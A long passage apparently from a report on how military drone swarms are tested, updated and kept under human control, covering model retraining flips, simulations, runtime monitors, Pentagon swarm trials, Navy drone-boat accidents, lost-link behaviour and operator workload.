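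A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that worked has stopped working. With ordinary code, if a test that used to pass now fails, programmers usually fix the code before they release it. Almost no retrained recognition model could pass every test that the previous version passed.

Suppose engineers run the old and new models on the same 10,000 labelled images. The old one gets 9,000 right and the new one 9,200. Comparing them image by image gives this:

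| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 |

The 300 images that the old model judged correctly and the new one gets wrong are negative flips. They make up 3 percent of the test and more than a third of the new model's 800 errors. Operators won't expect these errors, because the old model never made them.

The 300 flips matter much more if they are concentrated in one kind of object than if they are spread evenly over all kinds. Suppose the test includes 400 pictures of trucks under white netting, all of which the old model recognised, and 200 of the flips are among them. The new model then misses half of those trucks, even though average accuracy has risen from 90 to 92 percent. A regression test can find this only if the engineers have kept old labelled images of netted trucks and count them separately.

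Flips happen even when engineers change almost nothing. Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon, who named these flips in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), compared two copies of a network trained on the same large collection of photographs, changing only the random numbers that training started from. Both models were right 78.3 percent of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4 percent of the test pictures. If the differences split evenly, replacing one model with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2 percent of pictures without improving overall accuracy.

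Their remedy, focal distillation, adds a penalty during training whenever the new model's output departs from the old one's:

penalty = Σ (α + β × cᵢ) × D(newᵢ, oldᵢ)

Here D measures the difference between the two models' outputs for picture i, and cᵢ is 1 if the old model was right about that picture and 0 if it was wrong. The weight α determines how strongly the new model must imitate the old one in general, and β determines how much more strongly it must do so where the old one was right. In a test with a smaller network, this reduced negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the new model's overall error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 percent. Averaging the outputs of several models reduced flips further, to 1.70 percent, but took 187 million weights instead of 12 million, a heavy load for a drone's processor. On a collection of wildlife photographs, simply giving more weight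 in training to pictures the old model got right raised the flip rate from 7.77 to 11.07 percent.

Armies often retrain because a new type of vehicle has appeared, and adding a category makes the problem harder. The categories are then closer together, so smaller changes are enough to move a picture from one to another. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured this with photographs from the same collection. Adding new categories without any precaution flipped 9.15 percent of the pictures from the old categories. Focal distillation, which had removed almost two thirds of the flips when the categories stayed the same, reduced the rate only to 7.55 percent.

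The paper's own method raises the new categories' scores during training. This reduces the pressure on the model to learn sharp distinctions for the new categories and increases the pressure to keep the old ones apart. Engineers remove the boost after training. To protect accuracy on the new categories, the model also learns from a second model trained from scratch on all the data. This lowered the flip rate to about 6 percent, and one version did so without raising the overall error rate. At that rate, the updated model would still misclassify about 600 of every 10,000 pictures from the old categories that the previous model got right. The rates for thermal images of trucks will differ from those for everyday photographs, but nothing in this research suggests that engineers can retrain a model without causing any flips.

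Other researchers run the old model beside the new one and choose between their answers for each picture, which takes roughly twice the computing power. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a more limited change that keeps a single model and adds only the option of declining to answer, with a threshold set so that few previously correct answers are lost. On a drone, such an update could never change a correct "truck" to "trailer", but it could change it to "unknown", and the officer might then miss the truck.

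An update can also make a model easier to fool. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which small, deliberate changes to a picture did not fool the old model but fooled the new one. Tests on ordinary pictures would not reveal this, so the regression set should also include pictures of disguised vehicles.

### Simulation and digital twins

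In a simulation, engineers can fly a new version of the software thousands of times overnight and make drones fail or messages disappear whenever they like. Lott and Honary ran 112,500 simulated missions in their study of task allocation. That many runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 1 in 37,000, but only for the simulated robots. More runs can't reveal problems caused by something the simulator leaves out. Kolluri and colleagues, for instance, assume negligible communication loss and sensing error in their fluid-like swarm, and leave delays and battery drain for later work. Those simplifications are sensible for studying the flow rules alone, but the simulation can't show how the swarm would cope with jamming.

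A digital twin is a simulation that copies a particular system closely, often by running its actual software. Borghoff and colleagues built one that runs the real PX4 autopilot code for two aircraft and a ground vehicle on a simulated coast. Sensors detect an intruding drone, a supervisor approves a response, and the software sends one aircraft to meet the intruder and sends the ground vehicle to watch.

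The twin exposed a fault that tests of the separate programs could easily have missed. The supervisor's approval stayed valid for some time, so one program issued the mission again whenever the sensors confirmed the intruder. A second program treated each repeat as a new mission and assigned it to the nearest aircraft. As the intruder moved, a different aircraft became the nearest, and soon two aircraft were flying to the same point, where they collided. Each aircraft ran a safety monitor, but its distance sensor measured only straight ahead. The researchers fixed the fault by assigning each intruder only once.

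Simulation is also good at finding limits beyond which a mission suddenly fails. When the supervisor took up to 10 seconds to approve a response, the mission went ahead in every run. At 20 seconds it never did, because the sensors' confirmation expired after about 18.5 seconds. A field update that made confirmations expire sooner would leave the supervisor less time to approve a response, and a unit could discover this by running the simulation on a laptop before installing the update.

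But the twin uses the true positions of the simulated objects to calculate what its sensors detect, so it cannot test whether a recognition model would find a real drone against a real sky. It also leaves out real radio networks and the time a person needs to think. An independent gate prevented every collision in the fault tests described earlier, but each result comes from only ten runs. Zero collisions in ten runs is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 27.8 percent.

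### Real computers and real flights

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the drone's actual computer to a simulator, which sends it artificial sensor readings and reads its motor commands. This shows whether the computer can fit a new model in memory and run it fast enough without overheating. Engineers can also test the update process by cutting the power halfway through installation. Timing in particular has to be tested on real hardware. The safety monitor in the coastal twin took 100 to 190 milliseconds to react to a nearby obstacle because of delays in the simulation and its message system. The circuits planned for the real device should react in microseconds, but only testing them can confirm this.

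Tests on real drone computers run in real time, which limits the number of trials. A bench with eight drone computers, repeating a 25-minute search day and night, completes about 400 searches a week. If all of them succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.7 percent. With ten such benches, a week without failures would bring it below 0.1 percent. Eighty small computers are cheap for a force that buys drones by the tens of thousands, and they may be the best use of money for anyone who wants to update weekly. The benches can't catch faults caused by wind, mud or real radio signals.

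Only field trials include those things, and they are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. (The next section covers accidents with the US Navy's drone boats.) Published results are also often incomplete. US Africa Command has been testing CURTAIN CALL, a system that launches groups of drones to intercept other drones. Defense Daily's *U.S. AFRICOM Experimenting With ‘Zone Defense’ Concept For Countering Drones* (2026) describes a test with nine interceptors in a three-by-three arrangement. The command reported that the system reacted faster than in earlier trials but, as DroneXL (2026) points out, released no confirmed number of interceptions. Without the numbers of attempts and successes, nobody outside the programme can calculate a failure rate or tell whether the next version is better.

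A unit that can run only 20 field trials should run them in the conditions where its simulation is least reliable, because its engineers would learn far less from 20 more flights in good weather. They should write down beforehand what the simulation predicts. If it predicts that the drones will cover 95 percent of the farmland and they cover only 80 percent, the engineers cannot trust their other simulated results either.

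### Proofs for groups of any size

Engineers can sometimes prove that a program never breaks a certain rule, instead of running it many times. In model checking, a computer works through every state that a simplified model of the group can reach. It either confirms that the rule always holds or produces a sequence of steps that breaks it. The number of states soon becomes too large to check, as with the 25 drones in the previous section. A commander also needs the rule to hold for however many drones are available.

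Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will behave correctly however many copies run together. For some kinds of program, though, this can be decided. Suppose all the drones run the same program and react to a message's content regardless of which drone sent it. Four drones may then be able to produce every kind of interaction that forty can. If engineers can prove that, they only need to check groups of up to four. Researchers call such a number a cutoff. Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio, of Imperial College London, published methods of this type for robot swarms in 2015 and 2016.

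Some proofs are simple enough to do by hand. One is the earlier argument that averaging keeps every drone within the range of starting heights. It holds for any number of drones.

Proofs suit frequent updates because a computer can repeat the check after every change to the code. But the check covers only the rules someone thought to write down. The collision on the simulated coast came from a requirement the design had left unstated, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented it. Proofs for groups of any size also usually assume that all members run the same program, which is false when versions differ. Nobody can write an exact rule for what a truck looks like, so nobody can prove that a recognition model never misses one. Engineers can try to prove narrower claims, such as that a slight change in brightness won't alter the model's output for a given picture.

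### Monitors that run during the mission

Testing can't cover everything, so engineers can add a monitor that checks the software's output while the drones are in use. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Grosvenor and colleagues trace to a 2001 paper. A complicated program flies the vehicle while it stays well inside safe limits. If the vehicle nears a limit, a simple program that engineers have checked thoroughly takes over.

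A recognition model's confidence score is a poor way to monitor its reliability. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a learned model can give wrong answers with high confidence in conditions it has never encountered, and that its estimates of its reliability can fail in the same cases as its answers. A separately written monitor is better, though it can only check what it can measure. For example, it can check whether two drones are closer than a minimum distance or warn that alerts have tripled since the previous day's update, but it cannot detect a truck that the model missed.

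A monitor makes updates easier to test because it can stay the same while the software around it changes. If engineers have tested a collision gate 3,000 times and the update does not touch it, that evidence still counts, and they can accept more uncertainty about the new coordination code. This works only while the drones behave as the gate was designed to expect. In the coastal simulation, an aircraft flying at 5 metres a second needed about 4 metres to stop, so the researchers had the gate act at 10 metres. An update that doubled the speed would roughly quadruple the stopping distance, to about 16 metres, and the gate would then act too late, even though its code was unchanged and it had passed all its earlier tests.

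Monitors also have faults. When Borghoff and colleagues froze the monitor's clock at a plausible time and stopped its sensors, the monitor kept accepting the last readings as valid in all ten runs. When they held the clock at zero, it grounded a healthy aircraft every time.

### Swarm Forge

The Pentagon's main programme for testing swarms is Swarm Forge, which it announced in January 2026. A few days earlier, troops had held a demonstration at Camp Blanding in Florida, where one person commanded four small drones of three types against inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three. An official who was asked whether the drones had used AI did not say, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026).

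In the more ambitious call for proposals that followed, the Pentagon planned to hold a trial called a Crucible every three months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’*. Each swarm had to fly at least four drones at once and combine drones and software from more than one company. The programme's product is a "validated swarm package" of drones, software, coordination rules and tactics, ready to hand to a unit in 90 days or less.

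At 100 test flights a week, 90 days allows almost 1,300 flights. If none failed and the software stayed the same throughout, testers could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below about 0.23 percent. But developers will presumably keep fixing the software, and only flights after the last important fix count in full as evidence about the final version. Using several suppliers makes it harder to keep the software unchanged during testing, since each may release updates on its own schedule.

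The Pentagon also wanted operators to be able to adjust a swarm during a mission by changing its confidence thresholds and the types of object it looks for. Validating a package at one threshold doesn't validate it at others. Engineers could test the whole permitted range on recorded video and have the software refuse settings outside it, though such limits don't appear in the published summary.

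Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reports that officials chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for the event on 22–26 June. Officials had earlier described the event in their call as a way to narrow the field, but all 25 companies were to receive contracts for further work, including those that would only watch and not demonstrate their systems. The contracts are therefore not evidence of how well any of the swarms works. No scores or failure rates from the Crucible appear to be public, and neither does any list of packages that have reached troops.

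The US Air Force is allowing more time for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, much larger uncrewed aircraft that will fly with crewed fighters. Companies competing to supply the software will go through an initial six-month period and a second competitive round before the service picks a main supplier by summer 2027, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. An expensive aircraft justifies more caution than an expendable one if only the aircraft is at risk, but the difference is harder to justify if faulty software could harm people on the ground.

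### The Drone Dominance trials

The Drone Dominance programme has published more figures, but mostly about single drones. In its competitions, called Gauntlets, soldiers and marines fly companies' drones. At the first, early in 2026, operators got only two hours of training on each system, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. This is a fair test of how easy a drone is to learn, but it shows little about how well an experienced crew would do.

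The second Gauntlet took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in August. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that 23 types of drone from 19 companies made 1,858 flights. Officials said that all 11 types tested at long range reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

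There was clearly progress, but the two results are not directly comparable because the first is a share of drones and the second is a count of types. A type that reached 15 kilometres on only some of its flights would presumably satisfy the officials' wording. The 1,858 flights also average only about 81 per type, and a type with no failures in 81 flights could still fail up to 3.7 percent of the time. Pooling all the flights would produce a much better figure, but it wouldn't describe any drone that a soldier will receive.

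The conditions were harder than before. Crews repeated part of each run after dark, and some lanes had jamming and other defences against drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Judges considered performance in the field, the operators' opinions, and whether the company's factory and suppliers could keep up. ExecutiveGov's summary of the scoring includes nothing about whether a drone still works as well after a software update, although a drone that did well in August may have had several updates by the time it is delivered.

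The programme has not yet tested coordination much, either. Swarm Defense (2026), a competitor that grew out of a drone light-show company, says that the first phase covered individual performance and that only the third and fourth require one operator to control several drones. The third Gauntlet should begin around February 2027. Even then, one operator could control several drones without the drones acting as a swarm.

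Companies have little time for testing before the competitions. One of the eight companies in an extra round for reusable bomber drones, held in Michigan on 13 November, had developed its prototype in two and a half weeks, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. At 100 flights a week, that company could have made 250 test flights only if the drone had existed from the first day.

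### American guidance and the people to apply it

A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 on national security requires AI systems in use to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to undergo rigorous testing and evaluation, according to a summary by Grosvenor and colleagues. The summary gives no failure rate or number of trials. The Pentagon also has a December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be tested again after certain changes, a requirement covered in the section on legal review.

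The manual comes from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983 so that someone outside the weapons programmes would judge whether the weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46. He called some of its functions redundant, and the Pentagon expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

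The order reduced the number of people who can check from outside whether trials were hard enough and whether the results support the claims. It did not halve the number of test flights, because the army, navy and air force have their own test agencies, which run most of the trials. Frequent updates create more checking work, because someone has to decide each time which old results still count. A company or programme office with a delivery date has an incentive to decide that nearly all of them do. Automatic regression tests can take over much of the routine work, but a person still has to notice gaps in the test set, such as a lack of snow.

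### Testing in combat

Some people think troops should test new versions in combat because no test range reproduces an enemy who changes jamming methods every few weeks. A version held back three months for a perfect test may be useless by the time it arrives, and the delay can kill soldiers, just as a faulty update can. Combat also provides many trials. Ukrainian units recorded about 60,000 mission results a day in September 2026, so if one flight in twenty used a new version, the force would have 3,000 trials of it in a day.

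Nathan Ecelbarger, president of the U.S. National Drone Association, which helped run the Camp Blanding demonstration, argues for something less drastic than testing at the front. He told DefenseScoop that the question of how higher commands will handle hundreds of drones "won't be solved on paper or powerpoint", and he complained that rules at many American bases prevent realistic trials. His point is a good reason to open more ranges to live swarm tests, but it doesn't justify using the front line as a test range.

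The results of testing an update in combat are hard to interpret. The rule of three works only if someone knows whether each trial failed, and after a search of enemy ground, nobody can count the trucks that the drones missed. When a drone does not return, its log is usually lost too, so there is least evidence about the worst failures. Suppose the enemy brings down 20 percent of drones, and a fault in the update raises the total loss to 22 percent. A force would need about 6,500 flights with each version to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference, and by then it would have lost about 130 extra drones to the fault. If the enemy improved its jamming during those flights, the comparison would be valid only if units had flown both versions side by side.

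A failure in the field may also harm people who never agreed to take part in a test. A test director can clear a range beforehand, but in a village, an update that makes the model confuse tractors with military vehicles could kill a farmer before anyone notices the error.

For recognition models, engineers can get much of the benefit without most of this risk by running the old and new models on the same mission recordings, as the section on retraining suggests. If people label the cases in which the two models disagree, they will find the negative flips caused by actual weather and the enemy's actual camouflage. Coordination software is harder to test this way because its decisions change what happens next. Even in a hurry, a force needs to test a new version of that software on benches, in simulations and in some live trials before trusting it in combat. The force can then release the update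 to a few complete groups, on search or supply flights first, and keep the rest on the old version until the results are in.

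## What human control of a swarm consists of

People control a swarm by setting limits on it beforehand, intervening while it runs, and deciding which changes to its software to install. One person seldom does all three. A commander may choose the search area carefully but have no way to call the drones back. Another may be able to stop them at any moment but not know that a company replaced their recognition model the night before. The phrase "human in the loop" usually refers only to intervention.

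### Who holds which power

The officer who ordered the farmland search limited it to an area when she drew the rectangle. She could also set a time limit, such as noon, and a type of object to look for. The area and time limits are firmer because a drone can check them against its position and clock. An order to look for military vehicles works only as well as the recognition model, so retraining the model changes what the order means. If the new version labels tractors as military vehicles, the drones will treat them as such, even though her order has not changed.

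An operator intervenes by approving something the software proposes, redirecting the drones or stopping them. This requires a radio link, a screen that accurately shows what the drones are doing, and enough time to decide. The person who controls software updates often never sees the mission.

The systems described in earlier sections divide these powers differently. The crew of a V2U without a modem decides where to send it but cannot intervene after launch. An operator of Swarmer's software sets the zone, picks the targets and can call off the mission, but the company writes the code that determines which drone goes first. The team that runs DELTA's servers can change what thousands of users see but does not command any drones. A brigade workshop that rewrites open-source flight code overnight has more control over updates than most generals, but it still loses drones to jamming after the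 update.

Human control can consist of limits set beforehand, as in a Swedish test. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that the drone's software chose a target and the drone successfully bombed it, but that it relied on a map a person had drawn to determine where it could strike.

When a person controls a swarm by marking an area on a map, the degree of control depends on what the area contains. Marking a cleared test range with one old truck on it comes close to choosing the target, whereas a person who marks a village has chosen very little. People can also walk into an area after someone has marked it, so an area limit needs a time limit too. A drone that selects its own target may or may not have someone watching who can stop it.

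### The US Navy's boat tests

Three US Navy tests with drone boats went wrong in 2025, and in each the people nearby had less control than they needed.

In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that ran Lattice, Anduril's software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them unable to move and a possible hazard to other vessels. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. This account comes from a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report, quoted at length in Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

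The accounts differ on the number of boats. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that "over a dozen" boats were idled, and Anduril says several had to be towed back. All three figures can be right if the Navy meant to launch 30 boats.

Anduril replied that engineers fixed the software fault before testing resumed, according to Chomsky's summary in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company added that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions, and are the right place for such problems to appear. It runs thousands of tests a year and wrote that "we do fail … a lot". This is a reasonable answer about the fault, but a weaker one to the sailors, who had also complained about what the company's people told them.

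When a boat cannot accept a command, idling is sensible and much better than carrying on at speed. But a dozen or more boats stopped in the same stretch of water are an obstacle, and the crews evidently had no quick way to get them moving again.

The accident on 23 June was more dangerous. The fullest account is an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support boats were towing drone boats out to sea from a harbour in California, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. An operator on the dock then mistakenly sent one of the drones a message that disabled the safety lock keeping it out of autonomous mode.

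That boat ran software from L3Harris, an American defence company, which required it to stay 80 metres away from all other objects. It was tied to another boat, so it presumably could not get that far away. It sped up, slowed down and crossed back and forth in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone then turned back and advanced on the towboat, for reasons that remain unclear. A second captain put his boat between the drone and the first captain, whom a third boat pulled out of the water three minutes after the incident began.

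The captain of the towboat could not take over the drone. The operator on the dock had power over it and used that power without knowing. Disabling the lock changed a setting, so it was a field update under the broad definition. Nobody on the water had agreed to the update or could see it.

Other reports agree that a person sent a mistaken command but differ on the details. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California* reports that the command turned the engine on and that the drone hit the support boat, whereas Manson attributes the capsizing to the drone's erratic movements. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the first report of the accident, adds that the Navy stopped the test early and asked the Coast Guard and the local harbour patrol for help.

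In July, a boat made by the American company Saronic stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a drone boat from its rival BlackSea hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. David Jeans reported for Reuters in August that one person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mixture of software failures and human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software supplied by other companies. Manson describes a simpler cause for the June accident. The two explanations are consistent if the human error was sending the message and the software failure was accepting it while the boat was under tow.

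The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters. Two of Jeans's sources said that DIU, which had acquired technology for the tests, had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. Nobody gave a public reason. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and told Manson in a statement that the operator on the dock did not work for the company.

After the June accident, the drone boats got a physical button that blocks accidental commands of this kind and a prominent display of their current mode. These modest changes give people near a boat some control over it, and a bad radio link cannot make them fail.

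### Why a stop order may not reach every drone

Hills, jamming or the loss of a drone relaying messages can keep a stop order from reaching part of a swarm. If a drone then stays silent, the operator can't tell whether it missed the order, obeyed it and lost its radio, or crashed. An order can also arrive late. If the operator transmits only once a minute, as in the Ukrainian combat swarms, a drone flying at ten metres a second could cover almost 600 metres before it receives the order.

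Drones can relay a stop order to their neighbours, which helps when some are out of the operator's range. A relayed order needs a digital signature, just as a software update does. Otherwise, one captured drone could halt the whole group with a forged order.

A different approach is to give the drones permission that runs out. Each drone keeps working only if it has received a fresh message recently, so the operator can stop it by doing nothing. Suppose the ground station sends a message every five seconds, and a drone that misses six in a row must stop. At ten metres a second it travels about 300 metres after the last message that got through. If interference destroys half the messages at random, the chance that a drone has missed the last six is

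0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percent. In a group of eight, at least one drone will have lost its permission about 12 percent of the time. If a jammer destroys nine messages in ten, the figure for each drone rises to 53 percent, and more than half the group stops working.

Permission that expires protects people from a swarm that nobody can contact, but it also lets an enemy stop the swarm by jamming its communications. A force that expects heavy jamming will be tempted to do without the time limit. No setting avoids this trade-off, though a force can choose different settings for different tasks.

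When a drone does lose contact, its lost-link behaviour is usually one of four:

| Behaviour | Advantage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The owner gets the drone and its recordings back | It needs enough battery and a way to navigate, it may reveal the crew's position, and several drones may arrive at once |
| Hold | The link may come back, and the drone can then resume its task | The battery runs down, a winged aircraft has to circle, and a boat drifts into other traffic |
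| Land or stop | Movement ends quickly | The drone may come down on a road, in water or where an enemy can collect it |
| Continue | Jamming doesn't end the mission | Nobody can call the drone back, so the limits set beforehand are the only control left |

Designers can combine these. A search drone might hold for a minute, go back to the last place where it had a signal and then fly home. "Continue" is often the best choice for an unarmed search, where the worst likely result is a lost drone, but it is the most dangerous choice for an armed drone, because people can no longer intervene just when conditions have become unusual.

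Swarms complicate the choice because a drone can lose contact with the operator while still in contact with its neighbours, or the reverse. If one drone heads home, the others may take over its strip, including drones that have also lost the operator. The group then keeps dividing up work with nobody supervising. An update that reaches only half the drones makes this worse, because the operator may expect all eight to return and see four come back while four carry on.

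### How many drones one person can supervise

Even with a perfect link, a person can attend properly to only one thing at a time. Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed a simple estimate of the resulting limit in the early 2000s, which they called fan-out:

N = U / A + 1

Here U is how long a drone can work unattended, A is how long a person must then spend on it, and N is the number of drones one person can handle. With U = 110 seconds and A = 10 seconds, N is 12. While one drone works alone for 110 seconds, the operator has time for eleven others at ten seconds each. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention, N falls to about 4.7, so the operator can handle only four.

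The estimate of 12 drones is optimistic because it holds only if the operator is busy every second and the drones need help at evenly spaced times. Operators also take a moment to remember what a drone was doing. If this adds five seconds to each visit, one operator can handle 8 drones instead of 12.

In a 2007 study, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, three measures of performance were significantly worse, and so was people's awareness of what was happening. The results suggested that performance falls off once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. A 70 percent limit would again allow 8 drones instead of 12 in the example above.

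A year later Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting times to the fan-out estimate, using simulated drones that worked independently of one another. The number of drones one operator was predicted to control fell by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators lost track of the situation and did not notice when a drone needed attention. In a highly automated system, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, it still fell by 36 percent. An estimate of 12 drones would drop to about 4 with the larger reduction and about 8 with the smaller.

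Coordination software gets around part of this limit by letting a person give one order to a whole group. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues studied the commander of one of the swarms at the last OFFSET field exercise, with about a hundred aircraft and ground robots. They used body sensors to estimate the commander's workload. It often crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

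This is good evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred machines on a training site, but much weaker evidence that the person could have noticed one of them doing something wrong. Completing a mission requires the group as a whole to do well, while catching an error may depend on looking at a particular drone in a particular minute. The operator was also an expert from the team that built the system, whereas a soldier using it in the field might be tired and have only two hours of training.

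The useful measures in a swarm are therefore how many decisions reach a person and how long each takes. In the earlier example, the swarm's model raised 145 alerts from 10,000 objects, and 45 of the alerts were right. If one person has to check them all during a 25-minute search, each gets about ten seconds. After the update that doubled the rate of false alarms, there are about 244 alerts, and each gets about six seconds. If the person rejects 80 percent of false alarms when there are ten seconds to look and 60 percent when there are six, the number wrongly approved rises from about 20 to about 80, even though the approval rule hasn't changed and the model's accuracy has fallen by only one percentage point.

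### The Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon hopes to reduce the attention that drones need by letting people give orders in ordinary language. On 13 January 2026, DIU, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (DIU, 2026). The orchestrator is software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch input into tasks for a mixed fleet of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Companies compete in a series of increasingly difficult rounds, and any that fails one is out.

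Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes examples from the guidance for companies of orders the software must understand. A short one tells boats one to five to form a diagonal line. A longer one tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait, unless a threat crosses a named line.

To turn the second order into tasks, the software has to recognise the words, work out which vehicles they apply to, find the line on the map and decide what counts as a threat. It then has to give every vehicle a position, a way to save power and a condition for moving. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong plan that still looks orderly. The easiest protection is to have the software restate the plan in plain words and show it on the map before any vehicle moves, though reading it takes some of the attention that the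 voice command was meant to save.

When orders are in plain language, updates can also cause harm in a new way. If a company replaces the language model, the same sentence may produce a different plan, a negative flip in the meaning of an order. An order with the condition "unless a threat crosses" also depends on a recognition model, which someone else may have retrained that week. Engineers could keep a few hundred standard orders and check after each update that the orchestrator still turns them into the same tasks.

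The guidance does deal with lost links. According to Breaking Defense, the orchestrator must work when connections come and go, and must show operators realistically what they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is a good requirement, because a map that shows a drone's last known position as current encourages the operator to believe that a stop order will work.

OpenAI joined two of the competing defence companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, connect weapons or have any authority over targets. Google withdrew on 11 February after its submission had been successful. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026)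 reports, citing records, that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

This limit on OpenAI's role is clear on paper, but the translation software can still change which objects the drones pursue, even though nobody has given it authority over targets. For example, an officer might say "watch the trucks by the barn" and the software might pass on an order to follow every truck.

On 19 November 2026, the department said it had moved the programme forward and would publish results when the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Max Strasiser, a senior official for uncrewed systems, said the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and reduces workload. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries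 live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload.

There are no public figures yet for how many vehicles one person directed, how often the software misinterpreted an order or how quickly people noticed. In January the plan was to run the challenge's rounds one after another over about six months, but ten months later the challenge was still unfinished. Meanwhile, the office where Strasiser works supplied more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed vessels to American forces in the Middle East in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). Those drones can fly without an orchestrator, but as the stock grows, so does the pressure to accept whichever control software is available.

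### Software that waits for approval

Some designs make a person's approval a condition that the software cannot skip. Borghoff and colleagues built this into the simulated coastal defence described earlier. Radar and a radio detector must both pick up an intruding drone within three seconds of each other, and a camera must confirm it within another three. The software releases a mission only if it has a valid confirmation and a supervisor's approval for the same target at the same time. Each approval lasts 15 seconds. The system records the observations behind every command and the supervisor who approved it.

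Tying approval to one target and a short time improves on a general permission to respond, but it leaves gaps. A confirmation lasts ten seconds after the software issues it, even if the camera evidence behind it is already two seconds old, so a supervisor may be approving something the camera registered 12 seconds ago. The researchers know about this and have left the correction for later work. The approval also stays valid after the software acts on it, which led to the repeated missions in the earlier collision. Once an aircraft has its task, it follows the intruder by itself as new sensor reports arrive. If the sensors switched to a nearby fishing boat's drone, the approval might cover an object the supervisor had never considered.

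In the experiments, the researchers also set the supervisor's answer before each run instead of having a person decide during it. This is a proper way to test whether the software obeys a refusal, but it can't show whether a person would refuse at the right time.

Real vehicles have followed a similar rule. In October 2026 DARPA sent four ground vehicles across a range at Fort Knox in Kentucky to find a simulated enemy. One scouted ahead while the other three waited. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes Jason Gregory, a technical adviser, as saying that all movement and detection was autonomous but the vehicles fired only when a person told them to. The operator had started the mission with a tip and some satellite pictures and was apparently dealing with a single target. Human approval means most in conditions like these, and it would be harder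 to give carefully if a dozen targets appeared in the same minute.

Public descriptions of who chose the target can also conflict. In the Pentagon's film of the four-drone demonstration in Florida in January 2026, the narrator says the leading drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. The operator may have picked the targets first and the leading drone only located them again, or the narrator may have been describing a plan for later versions. The drones in the film would look the same whether a person or the software selected the targets.

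### Fewer operators, and whether approval means anything

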